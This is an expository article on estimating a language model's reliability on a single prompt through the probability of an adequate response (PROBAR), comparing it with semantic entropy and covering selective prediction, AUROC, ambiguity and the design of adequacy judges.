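# Measuring a language model's reliability on a single prompt by the probability of an adequate response

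## What the measure estimates

The adequacy probability measures how reliably a language model responds to a particular prompt. It is the probability that a response drawn from the model for that prompt is adequate, meaning that it meets a criterion stated beforehand, such as being a plausible answer under some reasonable reading of the question. This probability can't be read directly from the model, so one estimates it by drawing several responses, having a judge (usually another language model) label each as adequate or inadequate, and taking the share labeled adequate.

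Ilia and Aziz (2024) introduced that share in *Variability Need Not Imply Error* and called it PROBAR, for the probability a model assigns to adequate responses. The University of Amsterdam's record dates the paper 15 December 2024, and Ilia's profile there lists it as a manuscript submitted to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for computational linguistics conferences, so it is safest to treat it as a preprint.

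Ilia and Aziz wanted a way to warn users when a model's answer is likely to be wrong. A popular warning sign is disagreement among sampled responses. Semantic entropy, for instance, measures how widely the responses spread over different meanings, and its inventors took a wide spread as evidence that the model is likely to answer badly. Ilia and Aziz object that some prompts have many good answers. Their example is the question "What is a date?", which can be answered with a fruit, a day of the calendar or an evening out. A model that gives a different good answer every time gets the same semantic entropy as a model whose equally varied answers include bad ones. A model that mostly repeats one nonsensical answer gets a low semantic entropy, which suggests fairly high certainty. Counting the adequate responses distinguishes these cases.

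### Responses as draws from a distribution

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, a neural network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling method picks one. The simplest method draws a token at random using these probabilities. Other methods adjust the probabilities first. A low temperature favours the likelier tokens, while top-k and top-p sampling exclude unlikely ones.

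The network and the sampling method together define a probability distribution over whole responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, $p(y \mid x)$ is the long-run relative frequency of $y$ over repeated runs of the prompt. Under the simplest sampling method, it equals the product of the token probabilities along the response. Changing the temperature changes the distribution even if the network stays the same. An adequacy probability therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings, and a score computed at temperature 1 may not hold for a product that runs at 0.6.

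A sampled response is one draw from this distribution. The greedy response comes about differently: at every step one takes the most probable next token, with no randomness at all. (In practice small numerical differences between runs can still alter the text.)

The greedy response may not be the model's most probable response. Suppose a response can open with "It", at probability 0.6, or with "The", at 0.4. There are three possible continuations after "It", with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and only one after "The". Greedy decoding opens with "It" and takes the most likely continuation, which gives a response of probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while the response that opens with "The" has probability 0.4.

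### The definition and the estimate

Let $a$ be the judge, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a verdict of adequate or inadequate. Let $Y$ stand for a response not yet drawn. The adequacy probability of the prompt is

$$p(x) = \Pr\big(a(x,Y) = \text{adequate} \mid X = x\big).$$

This is the same as adding up $p(y \mid x)$ over all the responses that the judge would accept. The sum runs over far too many possible texts for anyone to compute, hence the sampling. With $N$ sampled responses $y_1, \ldots, y_N$, PROBAR is

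$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{\text{number of } y_1, \ldots, y_N \text{ that the judge calls adequate}}{N}.$$

Suppose a model answers "What is a date?" ten times. Four responses describe the fruit, three the calendar day and one the evening out, and two claim that a date is a kind of clock. The judge accepts eight and rejects two, so the score is 8/10 = 0.8. Repeated responses count each time they occur, because how often a response recurs is the evidence for its probability. The score would be the same if all eight accepted responses described the same meaning.

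The measure is easy to interpret because it is a probability. If the judge is perfect, $p(x)$ is the chance that the next sampled response is adequate. At $p(x) = 0.8$, a user who runs the prompt again has an 80% chance of getting an adequate response. An entropy of 1.3 can't be interpreted this way. If the judge is imperfect, $p(x)$ is the chance that this judge will accept the next response, which is less interesting than the chance that the response is adequate.

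The estimate also applies only to the exact wording of the prompt. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, compared repeated answers to one wording of a question with answers to different wordings of it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed fixed and 17.2% when it changed. The rate was higher with changed wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set they tested. So a high score on one phrasing is weaker evidence about how the model will answer a user who phrases the same question differently.

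### One prompt against a benchmark average

Benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, is the usual measure of how good the model is at something. If each answer is a sampled response, the expected accuracy is the average of the model's success probabilities on the individual questions, and those probabilities can't be recovered from the average.

Suppose one model has an adequacy probability of 0.5 on each of two prompts, and another has 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Both average 0.5, so a benchmark of these two prompts could not distinguish them. A user who knows the second model's probabilities can accept every answer to the first prompt and ignore every answer to the second, without ever accepting an inadequate answer or ignoring an adequate one. Knowing the first model's probabilities doesn't help the user decide which answers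 to accept, because every answer to either prompt is as likely to be adequate as inadequate. An instance-level measure distinguishes the two models because it gives a separate value for each instance, which is one prompt with any context that comes with it.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines the same quantity for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its per-task success probability is the expected value of a grader's verdict over repeated runs of one task. In the paper's worked example, an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on a task that makes up three quarters of the workload and 0.8 on a task that makes up the rest. The weighted average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which is not the agent's success probability on either task.

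Real models often show the same thing. Faghih and colleagues estimated, for each question, the share of equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. They mostly used greedy decoding, so the variation comes from the wording, but the arithmetic of averages is the same. They then ranked the models in each of 118 pairs, whose averages were within two points of each other, by the chance of at least one success in five wordings and by the chance of five successes in five. The two rankings disagreed for 53% of the pairs. For example, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had averages within 0.1 points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on the chance of five successes and 9.3 points behind on the chance of at least one.

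Per-question success probabilities are common in the evaluation literature under several names. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), for example, uses "solve probability" and estimates it as PROBAR does, by the fraction of correct samples. However, a benchmark grader normally checks responses against an answer key or a test, while PROBAR's adequacy classifier uses only the prompt and the response. PROBAR can therefore compute a score for a new user question that nobody has answered, which is when a warning is useful. Any mistakes the classifier makes directly affect that score.

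### Why the score does not describe the greedy response

The greedy response is one fixed text that is either adequate or not, and $p(x)$ is not the probability that it is adequate. In the earlier example, where the response opens with "It" or "The", if the judge accepted every response except the greedy one, $p(x)$ would be 0.76, but greedy decoding would fail every time.

The score gives a little information about whether the greedy response is adequate. Let $q$ be the probability of drawing the greedy response by sampling. If the greedy response is adequate, $p(x)$ includes $q$ and is therefore at least $q$. If it is inadequate, $p(x)$ is at most $1 - q$. A score below $q$ therefore shows that the greedy response is inadequate, and a score above $1 - q$ shows that it is adequate. Any other score is consistent with both. For a one-word answer, $q$ may be large enough for these bounds to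 help. For a response several hundred tokens long, $q$ is usually so small that they are almost useless.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, give a striking case from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A boy has signed up for ten karate classes for $60, his parents will not renew if the cost comes to more than $10 a class, and the question is how many classes he can miss. The greedy response of the model Qwen2-7B-Instruct ends in the right number, 4. Of 128 sampled responses, 89% were wrong. A sound judge of final answers would put $p(x)$ near 0.11 on a prompt that greedy decoding gets right. (The greedy reasoning is poor, as it happens: it subtracts a price of six dollars from ten and lands on 4 by luck. A judge that also reads the working might well reject it.)

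This also happens on ordinary prompts. The same model scored 83.5% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 72.0% on average with sampling at temperature 1. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 58.5% with greedy decoding to 31.8% with sampling. But GPT-4-Turbo's score on GSM8K barely changed, from 84.5% to 83.8%.

These models date from 2024, and some later models are less accurate with greedy decoding than with sampling. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) reports a difference of 12 to 18 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model that reasons at length before it answers, because greedy decoding makes it repeat itself endlessly. For Qwen2.5-Math, greedy and sampled accuracy differ by at most 1.7 points. Zenn and Geiping, in *When are likely answers right?*, find more generally that whether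 a likelier response is also more correct depends on the task, the model and the decoding method. No fixed correction would therefore turn $p(x)$ into an estimate of whether the greedy response is adequate.

How much this matters depends on which response the user receives. *Light-R1* (2025) notes that models with long chains of reasoning commonly run at temperature 0.6. Their users then receive sampled responses, and the plain reading of $p(x)$ applies if the score comes from the same settings. Users of some products cannot request greedy decoding. Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k setting a user sends, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

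Ilia and Aziz mostly scored greedy responses. In their question-answering tests, they treated the greedy response as the model's answer and used PROBAR, computed from ten sampled responses, to predict whether that answer was right. This use is legitimate, but it assumes that greedy decoding tends to succeed on prompts with high adequacy probabilities, which only experiments can confirm.

### Selective prediction, coverage and AUROC

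The standard way to put a confidence score to work is selective prediction: deliver the answer when the score passes a threshold and withhold it otherwise. The idea is much older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to work by Chow in 1970 on when a classifier should decline to classify. Two numbers describe the outcome. Coverage is the share of all prompts for which the system delivers an answer. Selective precision is the share of delivered answers that are correct. (Many papers report selective risk instead, which is one minus selective precision.)

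Suppose a model has answered four prompts, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. A correctness judge with reference answers in hand finds the answers right, wrong, right and wrong, in that order. The choice of threshold then has these effects:

| Deliver if the score is at least | Answers delivered | Coverage | Selective precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
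| 0.5 | 3 | 75% | 67% |
| 0 | 4 | 100% | 50% |

A stricter threshold costs coverage and ought to buy precision, though with so few answers the exchange is bumpy.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. It measures how well the score ranks answers without fixing a threshold. The example has two correct and two incorrect answers, which make four pairs. The correct answer at 0.9 scores higher than both incorrect ones, while the correct answer at 0.6 scores higher than the one at 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.8. The correct answer has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a score unrelated to correctness gives about 0.5.

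AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all four would leave it at 0.75. A good AUROC is therefore no evidence that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of an adequate response, and reading $p(x)$ as that probability requires a separate test.

AUROC can also hide differences that matter to someone setting a threshold. Four answers ranked from highest score to lowest might be right, wrong, wrong, right, or they might be wrong, right, right, wrong. Both orders have an AUROC of 0.5, but a system that delivers only its top answer is correct with the first order and wrong with the second. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) therefore reports the error rate at a fixed coverage alongside AUROC.

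## Choosing between adequacy probability and entropy

Selective prediction works with any score that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Low entropy can serve as such a score, and computing it doesn't require judging whether an answer is right. Roughly, entropy is better when a question's right answers all mean the same thing and no competent judge is available. The adequacy probability is better when a question has several good answers with different meanings, or when the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

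### Entropy over texts and over meanings

Shannon entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads. For the responses to a prompt $x$ it is

$$H(Y \mid X = x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \ln p(y \mid x).$$

A low-probability response has a large $-\ln p(y \mid x)$, and the formula averages this quantity over the responses. The entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same text and $\ln M$ if it gives $M$ texts equally often. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. As with $p(x)$, the sum has far too many terms to compute, so one estimates it from samples.

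Suppose a model names the capital of France ten times, with "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times and "Lyon" twice. Counted as three different texts, these have an entropy of 1.03 nats. But the first two mean the same thing, and the variation between them is no reason to doubt the answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) to remove this kind of variation. The calculation has three steps:

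1. Sample several responses from the model.
2. Group the responses that have the same meaning. A separate entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, compares the responses in pairs. Two responses belong together only if each follows from the other. "In April 1912" implies "in 1912", for example, but not the other way round, so strictly these are two meanings.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy of the totals.

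Writing $G$ for the group a response falls into, the result is

$$H(G) = -\sum_{g} p(g \mid x) \ln p(g \mid x).$$

In the example the groups have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy is 0.50 nats. (The original method adds up the model's own probabilities for the distinct responses in each group. Ilia and Aziz instead use each group's share of the samples, counting repeats, and so do the examples here.)

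In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal used semantic entropy to detect hallucinations, meaning fluent but false answers. The premise that variation in meaning signals error is sound when a model is asked for the capital of France. At most one city can be right, so a model that names five cities equally often must be wrong at least 80% of the time. This argument depends on the answers being mutually exclusive.

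### Three models and one ambiguous question

Several different answers to "What is a date?" can all be adequate. Suppose three models answer it ten times each. Model C describes the fruit, the calendar day, the evening out, the person you spend it with and the palm tree, twice each. Model E also gives five meanings twice each, but they are the fruit and four nonsensical meanings. Model F gives one nonsensical meaning nine times and describes the fruit once.

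| Model | Meanings among ten responses | Semantic entropy (nats) | Adequacy probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Five, all adequate | 1.609 | 1.0 |
| E | Five, one adequate | 1.609 | 0.2 |
| F | Two, the rarer one adequate | 0.325 | 0.1 |

The models follow three that Ilia and Aziz label C, E and F in an illustration, but the counts here are invented.

C and E have the same semantic entropy, $\ln 5$, although C is always right and E is usually wrong. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) makes the same point about measures based on the probability of a response. If a prompt has $N$ equally valid answers and a model spreads its probability evenly over them, each answer gets an uncertainty of $\ln N$, regardless of the model's knowledge of the subject. F has by far the lowest entropy and the worst answers. A system that delivers answers when entropy is low would deliver F's answers before C's.

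Rescaling the entropy doesn't help. Ilia and Aziz noticed that entropies are hard to compare between prompts with different numbers of groups. They therefore divide each entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of groups, and subtract the result from 1 to get a confidence score. C and E then both score 0, and F scores 0.53.

### What semantic entropy adds up

The chain rule for entropy explains these results. Suppose every group is either wholly adequate or wholly inadequate. One can then discover the meaning of a response in two stages, first learning whether it is adequate and then learning which of the adequate or inadequate meanings it has. The uncertainties of the two stages add up:

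$$H(G) = h(p) + p \, H(G \mid \text{adequate}) + (1-p) \, H(G \mid \text{inadequate}),$$

where $p$ is short for $p(x)$ and

$$h(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p) \ln (1-p).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the response is adequate. The second comes from variation among good answers and the third from variation among bad ones. For the three models they are:

| Model | $h(p)$ | From good answers | From bad answers | Total |
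|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 |
| E | 0.500 | 0 | 1.109 | 1.609 |
| F | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |

All of C's entropy comes from good answers, which are harmless, and most of E's comes from bad ones. The total is the same.

Another reason F's entropy is low is that the function $h$ has the same value at $p$ and at $1-p$, so $h(0.1) = h(0.9)$. A model that described the fruit nine times and talked nonsense once would also have a semantic entropy of 0.325. The first term is therefore small whenever a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

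(The formula needs a correction if one group can hold both adequate and inadequate responses. This happens if the criterion covers something besides meaning, such as politeness. One then subtracts the uncertainty about adequacy that remains once the group is known.)

The decomposition also shows when the two scores agree. If only one meaning is adequate, the second term vanishes. Let $W$ be the entropy of the wrong answers among themselves. Then

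$$H(G) = h(p) + (1-p) W.$$

If $W$ stays fixed, the entropy falls as $p$ rises, as long as $p$ is above $1/(1+e^{W})$. When all the wrong answers have the same meaning, $W$ is 0 and the threshold is 1/2. When they spread evenly over four meanings, $W$ is $\ln 4$ and the threshold is 1/5. So on factual questions that a model usually gets right, or gets wrong in many different ways, low entropy and high adequacy probability should identify mostly the same prompts. Below the threshold, entropy falls as the model gets worse.

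### Ambiguity and ignorance

Researchers separate two causes of variation in a model's answers. The first, usually called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the question. For example, "Who won the championship in 2024?", from *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), doesn't name the sport. The second, usually called epistemic uncertainty, comes from the model, which may lack the knowledge to answer even a clear question. Rewording a question can remove some ambiguity but not all of it. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several right answers however it is phrased.

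Semantic entropy responds to both causes, and a user who wants a warning about errors cares mainly about ignorance. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, worked out when entropy can still serve as a measure of ignorance. They assume that each question has a true distribution $t$ over meanings, which they compare with the model's distribution $m$. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", $t$ gives Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. The model's total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

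$$-\sum_g t(g) \ln m(g) = H(t) + \mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, m).$$

The entropy $H(t)$ measures the ambiguity of the question. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and Tomov and colleagues treat it as the model's ignorance.

If only one meaning is right, $H(t)$ is 0 and the ignorance reduces to $-\ln m(\text{right meaning})$. If the judge accepts exactly that meaning, this equals $-\ln p(x)$, so ignorance as they define it and the adequacy probability are the same quantity on different scales. They prove two results for this case.

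First, high entropy rules out a high probability of an adequate response. Suppose a model's answers fall into two meanings with an entropy of at least 0.50 nats. Neither meaning can then have a probability above 0.8, so $p(x)$ is at most 0.8. We can conclude this without knowing which meaning is right.

The second result, that low entropy implies little ignorance, holds only with a certain probability. If the entropy is at most 0.325 nats, one meaning has a probability of at least 0.9. If that meaning is wrong, $-\ln p(x)$ is at least $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. So if $-\ln p(x)$ averages 0.46 over all questions, at most 0.46/2.3 = 20% of them can be confident mistakes. If 80% of questions have low entropy, the model answers at least three quarters of those correctly with a probability of at least 0.9. The guarantee therefore depends on the model doing well on average, and it weakens as the model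 gets worse.

Both results depend on $H(t)$ being 0. Tomov and colleagues prove that when a question can have several right answers, no calculation on the model's distribution alone can measure ignorance. Any given model distribution over $K$ meanings might match the true distribution exactly, which would make the ignorance 0. With the same model distribution, the only right answer might instead be the meaning to which the model assigns the lowest probability. That probability is at most $1/K$, so the ignorance would be at least $\ln K$.

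To test this, they estimated the true answer distributions for two sets of questions with several answers, MAQA (468 questions) and AmbigQA (2,553), by counting how often each answer occurs alongside the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. For six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, they measured how often a score correctly identified which of two questions the model was more ignorant about, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on TriviaQA, whose questions they treat as having one answer, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA and 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA. Small predictors trained to estimate ignorance from the models' internal states did little better on MAQA and AmbigQA, at 0.56 to 0.65. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores ranked the models' ignorance backwards.

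This is strong evidence that entropy doesn't measure ignorance in their sense on ambiguous questions. It is weaker evidence that entropy fails to predict wrong answers, because the two targets differ. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, so its adequacy probability is 1, but its divergence from the true distribution is infinite because it gives Anna a probability of 0. It is also debatable whether a well-informed model should name each princess in proportion to her mentions on Wikipedia. Tomov and colleagues argue that an ideal model would converge on the frequencies in its training data, though they acknowledge nobody has shown this for language models.

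### Predicting errors on ambiguous questions

In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested whether an uncertainty score predicts that an answer is wrong, which is the question that matters for selective prediction. They compared six scores, including semantic entropy, on five models' answers to three sets of questions. For each question, they took one greedy response and ten sampled ones. They then trained a small neural network to predict errors from the scores.

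Semantic entropy tracked the error rate closely on questions with little ambiguity. On highly ambiguous questions, the error rate was similar whether entropy was low or high, because such questions can have more than one valid answer. For example, both 256 and 21 are valid answers to "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", since the game has 256 levels but stops getting harder after 21. The network trained on semantic entropy gave this question a 73.8% chance of error.

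Staliūnaitė and colleagues then added information about ambiguity. They trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, and blended the two according to an estimate of how ambiguous each question was. They measured performance by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for withholding answers at random and 1 for withholding them in the best possible order. For semantic entropy with the model Qwen3-14B, the ratio rose from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA.

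Ambiguity probably accounts for only part of these gains. With human labels in place of the estimates, the ratio on AmbigQA was 0.471, a smaller improvement. The difference is larger for another of the six scores, which is based on mutual information. On TriviaQA, its ratio rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with estimated ambiguity but was 0.196 with ambiguity labels, which came from a language model. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. It seems at least as likely that their estimates carry information about errors that is unrelated to ambiguity. If so, the gain of 0.05 with human labels better indicates how much knowing about ambiguity helps on AmbigQA. They also chose their networks' settings on the same data they report for these two sets, so all of the scores may be somewhat optimistic.

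The third set shows the problem clearly. It consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", and both answers count as right where the evidence conflicts. All five models therefore scored 100% on the ambiguous questions. Semantic entropy was almost useless on this set, with a ratio of 0.086 for Qwen3-14B. Adding the ambiguity labels raised the ratio to 0.968, mostly because the label alone is nearly enough to predict whether the answer will count as right. There were only 100 test questions, so the exact figures matter less than the reason for them.

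An earlier study seems to point the other way. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) wrote the multi-answer questions that Tomov's group later adapted, and concluded in *MAQA* that entropy and consistency remain useful on them. They measured consistency as the average agreement between pairs of responses, using five responses per question. Its AUROC for predicting correct answers, averaged over five models, was 78.7% on single-answer questions and 78.1% on multi-answer questions. The AUROC for entropy, averaged over six models, fell from 66.4% to 61.2%. They computed entropy on only the first token of each answer, so these results aren't direct evidence about semantic entropy.

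The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Yang and colleagues asked for every answer at once. One of their questions was who judged the first season of "Britain's Got Talent". A model that knows all three judges will name all three each time, so every complete and correct response has the same meaning. Entropy ought to work on such questions, because in effect only one meaning is adequate. Tomov's group asked for one answer out of several, so a model can give a different good answer each time.

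Yang and colleagues' results on AmbigQA, which contains questions that are ambiguous in the ordinary sense, are harder to dismiss. With Llama-3-8B, the AUROC of consistency was 82.3% for questions with one accepted answer and 82.5% for questions with several, and the AUROC of entropy was only about two points lower for questions with several. They explain that the model mostly picks one interpretation and answers that. Ilia and Aziz likewise found that the answers of the models they tested on AmbigQA varied mostly in wording.

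The chain-rule decomposition explains this. Its second term depends on how much the model varies among good answers, and a model may give only one good answer to a question that has many. Ambiguous questions alone therefore don't make entropy misleading. Sampling some responses and reading the groups can show whether entropy will work for a particular model and kind of prompt. If several groups are often good at once, entropy will give false alarms.

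### Repeated mistakes

Entropy can also miss errors on unambiguous questions. If every sampled response has the same meaning, semantic entropy is 0, whether that meaning is right or wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan et al., 2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of such unanimous answers are wrong.

Ma and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, on TriviaQA and on CSQA, a set of Chinese factual questions. Semantic entropy gives every question with unanimous answers the same score, so its AUROC on those questions is exactly 50%. The precision they report for this constant score should equal the share of correct answers, which suggests that about 44% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers on CSQA were wrong, but only about 14% of ERNIE's on TriviaQA.

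Ma and colleagues propose semantic energy, a remedy that needs no judge. Before a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, it computes a raw score for each, called a logit. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities don't reflect the overall size of the logits. Semantic energy averages the logits of the chosen tokens, on the theory that they are larger for material the model has learned well. Among unanimous answers, it reached an AUROC of 58.9% to 66.7%, which is better than chance but leaves most of the problem unsolved. It also requires access to logits, which many commercial services don't provide.

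In these cases, the adequacy probability helps if the judge detects the mistake, because ten identical wrong answers then score 0. Ilia and Aziz think this is why PROBAR outperformed semantic entropy even on their unambiguous prompts. But if the judge makes the same mistake as the model, the ten answers score 1, and the adequacy probability gives no more warning than entropy does.

### Where entropy is the better choice

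Comparing two answers usually takes less knowledge than judging whether either is correct. Suppose someone asks for the birth year of an obscure painter, and ten responses give ten different years. An entailment model can put these into ten groups without any information about the painter. Only one year can be right, so at least nine of the ten responses are wrong. An adequacy classifier that hasn't learned the year might accept all ten as plausible, which would make the estimated adequacy probability 1.

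Entropy therefore suits questions with one right meaning, particularly on specialised subjects where a judge would have to guess. *Why Don't You Know?* supports this with experiments in which uncertainty measures based on token probabilities or consistency worked best when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty. Ilia and Aziz, too, argue that semantic entropy works where one strongly expects correct responses to differ only in wording, which rules out most dialogue and storytelling, as well as any service that can't predict what its users will ask.

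Someone who wants to detect ambiguity, perhaps to ask the user what they meant, may need neither score. *From Answers to Interpretations* finds that variation in answers can be a redundant or misleading sign of ambiguity. It proposes generating plausible interpretations of the question instead of answers, and measuring uncertainty over those interpretations. This method detects ambiguity better and with less computation.

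### The objection to an outside judge

One might object that the adequacy probability doesn't measure the model's uncertainty, because replacing the judge changes the score even though the model stays the same. On this view, entropy at least describes the model itself.

*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) treats a model's possible outputs as a tree in which each branch adds a token and has a probability. To measure uncertainty, they first choose an objective, a rule for deciding which outputs count as alike. If the rule puts every output into exactly one group, a group's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. Grouping by exact wording leads to Shannon entropy, and grouping by meaning leads to semantic entropy. Herbold and Lemmerich also mention correctness as a possible objective.

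PROBAR fits this scheme with two groups, adequate and inadequate. Model E's ten responses form five groups of two when sorted by meaning, but one group of two and one of eight when sorted by adequacy. In both cases the probabilities come from the model, and an outside procedure groups the responses. For semantic entropy that procedure is an entailment model, and if it separated "a fruit" from "a sweet fruit", the entropy would rise without any change in the responses.

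What PROBAR adds is a label saying which group is good. Without the label, one could still compute the entropy of the two groups, but that is $h(p)$, which is the same for a model that is right 90% of the time and one that is wrong 90% of the time. The label is also where the objection has force. A judge that accepted only the calendar day as an answer to "What is a date?" would lower model C's score from 1 to 0.2. Herbold and Lemmerich treat the judge's interpretation as a source of uncertainty in its own right, since a language model used as a judge may give different verdicts on the same response. The score is then

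$$p(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \Pr(\text{judge accepts } y \mid x, y).$$

If a judge randomly rejects one good response in ten, model C's score falls to 0.9 although all its responses are good.

The objection is right about the name. Model C has an adequacy probability of 1, but its responses are split evenly among five meanings, so it would be odd to call it certain. Entropy is the better measure of how concentrated a model's responses are on one meaning, but that isn't what a user needs to know before relying on an answer. *Position*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that most current uncertainty methods amount to clustering a model's outputs, and that they measure whether the outputs are consistent with one another rather than whether they are correct. Any score computed from group sizes alone has this limit. Models C and E both have five groups of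 two, so they would get the same score, and only someone who reads the responses and knows what a date is can tell which model to trust.

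## Defining adequacy and building the classifier

An adequacy probability is undefined until someone decides what counts as adequate. Criteria that sound alike can accept quite different responses. The chosen criterion goes into the classifier's prompt, so it is worth settling before choosing a judge.

### One question under several criteria

Abg-COQA is a dataset of questions, some of them ambiguous, about short passages. In one passage, a girl sits on a brown chair in a library while her mother finds a red book and, later, a green one. The question is "What colour was it?" The dataset lists three plausible answers: red, green, and the clarifying question "Do you mean the first book?"

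Ilia and Aziz tried several criteria on questions like this. A response could count as adequate if the passage supports it, if it is plausible given the passage, or if the passage doesn't contradict it. Read literally, these criteria disagree about some responses:

| Response | Supported by the passage | Plausible given the passage | Not contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" or "Green" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
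| "Do you mean the first book?" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Red, with gold lettering" | No | Debatable | Yes |
| "Brown" | No | No | No |

The clarifying question makes no claim, so the passage can't support it, though the question may be the most helpful response. The gold lettering is invented. A criterion that only rules out contradictions accepts such details, so it is a poor choice for anyone worried about hallucination.

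For AmbigQA, whose questions come without a passage, Ilia and Aziz asked the judge whether each answer was plausible given the judge's training data. Under this criterion, a false answer passes if the judge has learned it as fact. The criterion would also be useless for the library question, because any colour is plausible without the passage.

They used an even weaker criterion for next-word prediction, where the response is a single word that continues a text. The word was adequate if the text remained grammatical and comprehensible, even if the resulting statement was false, as in "Paris is the capital of Spain."

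### Refusals, partial answers and multiple answers

When Ilia and Aziz labelled responses by hand, they used seven labels and then reduced them to a yes or no:

| Label | Adequate? |
|---|---|
| Inability to answer, such as "I don't know" | No |
| Wrong | No |
| Fully matches one plausible answer | Yes |
| Partly matches one plausible answer | Yes |
| Gives several plausible answers | Yes |
| Gives all plausible answers | Yes |
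| Plausible, but not among the listed answers | Yes |

A response counts as a partial match if it contains only part of a listed answer or all of it with additional information. This definition is lenient, and other researchers have used different criteria.

If responses are labelled only adequate or inadequate, a model that refuses to answer nine times out of ten and is right once scores 0.1, the same as a model that is wrong nine times and right once. The second model is more dangerous. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses three labels, correct, incorrect and not attempted, which make it possible to report the chance of a refusal separately. If ten responses contain four right answers, one wrong answer and five refusals, the adequacy score is 0.4, but four of the five attempted answers are right. If a question has no answer, a refusal may be the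 only adequate response.

Refusals can be hard to recognise. The same paper compared a language-model judge with a person on 100 responses to unanswerable questions, and they agreed in 84 cases on whether the response was a refusal. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge labelled the response a refusal and the person didn't.

Whether a response that gives several answers is adequate depends on the question. For the library question, "red or green, depending on the book" is better than either colour alone. For the capital of France, "Paris or Lyon" is a hedge, which the grading prompt in *Why Don't You Know?* counts as incorrect on questions with a single answer.

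Partial answers cause the most disagreement. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), an annotator and several language models graded 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Agreement between the annotator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 83.9% when "incomplete" counted together with "correct", and 68.7% when it didn't. It therefore makes sense to collect the detailed labels first and reduce them to yes or no afterwards, so that the rule for what counts as adequate can change without relabelling the answers.

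### People, entailment models and language models

A judge can be a person, an entailment model or a prompted language model. Human judgement is the standard for the other two, but people are too slow to label ten responses to every user's prompt. They also disagree. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}},$$

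which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, had pairs of physicians judge whether medical answers met particular criteria. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements. Chance alone would give about 50%, so kappa was only 0.51. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), by contrast, two people reached 0.88 on legal answers when they had the official answer and the relevant documents in front of them.

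Entailment models, which are used to group responses for semantic entropy, can also judge adequacy. The first step is to turn the question and response into a statement, such as "The book was red." The model then estimates the probabilities that the passage entails the statement, contradicts it, or does neither. Ilia and Aziz accepted a response if the probability of entailment was above 0.5. They tried two such models, DeBERTa-Large and a version of RoBERTa-large trained on harder examples.

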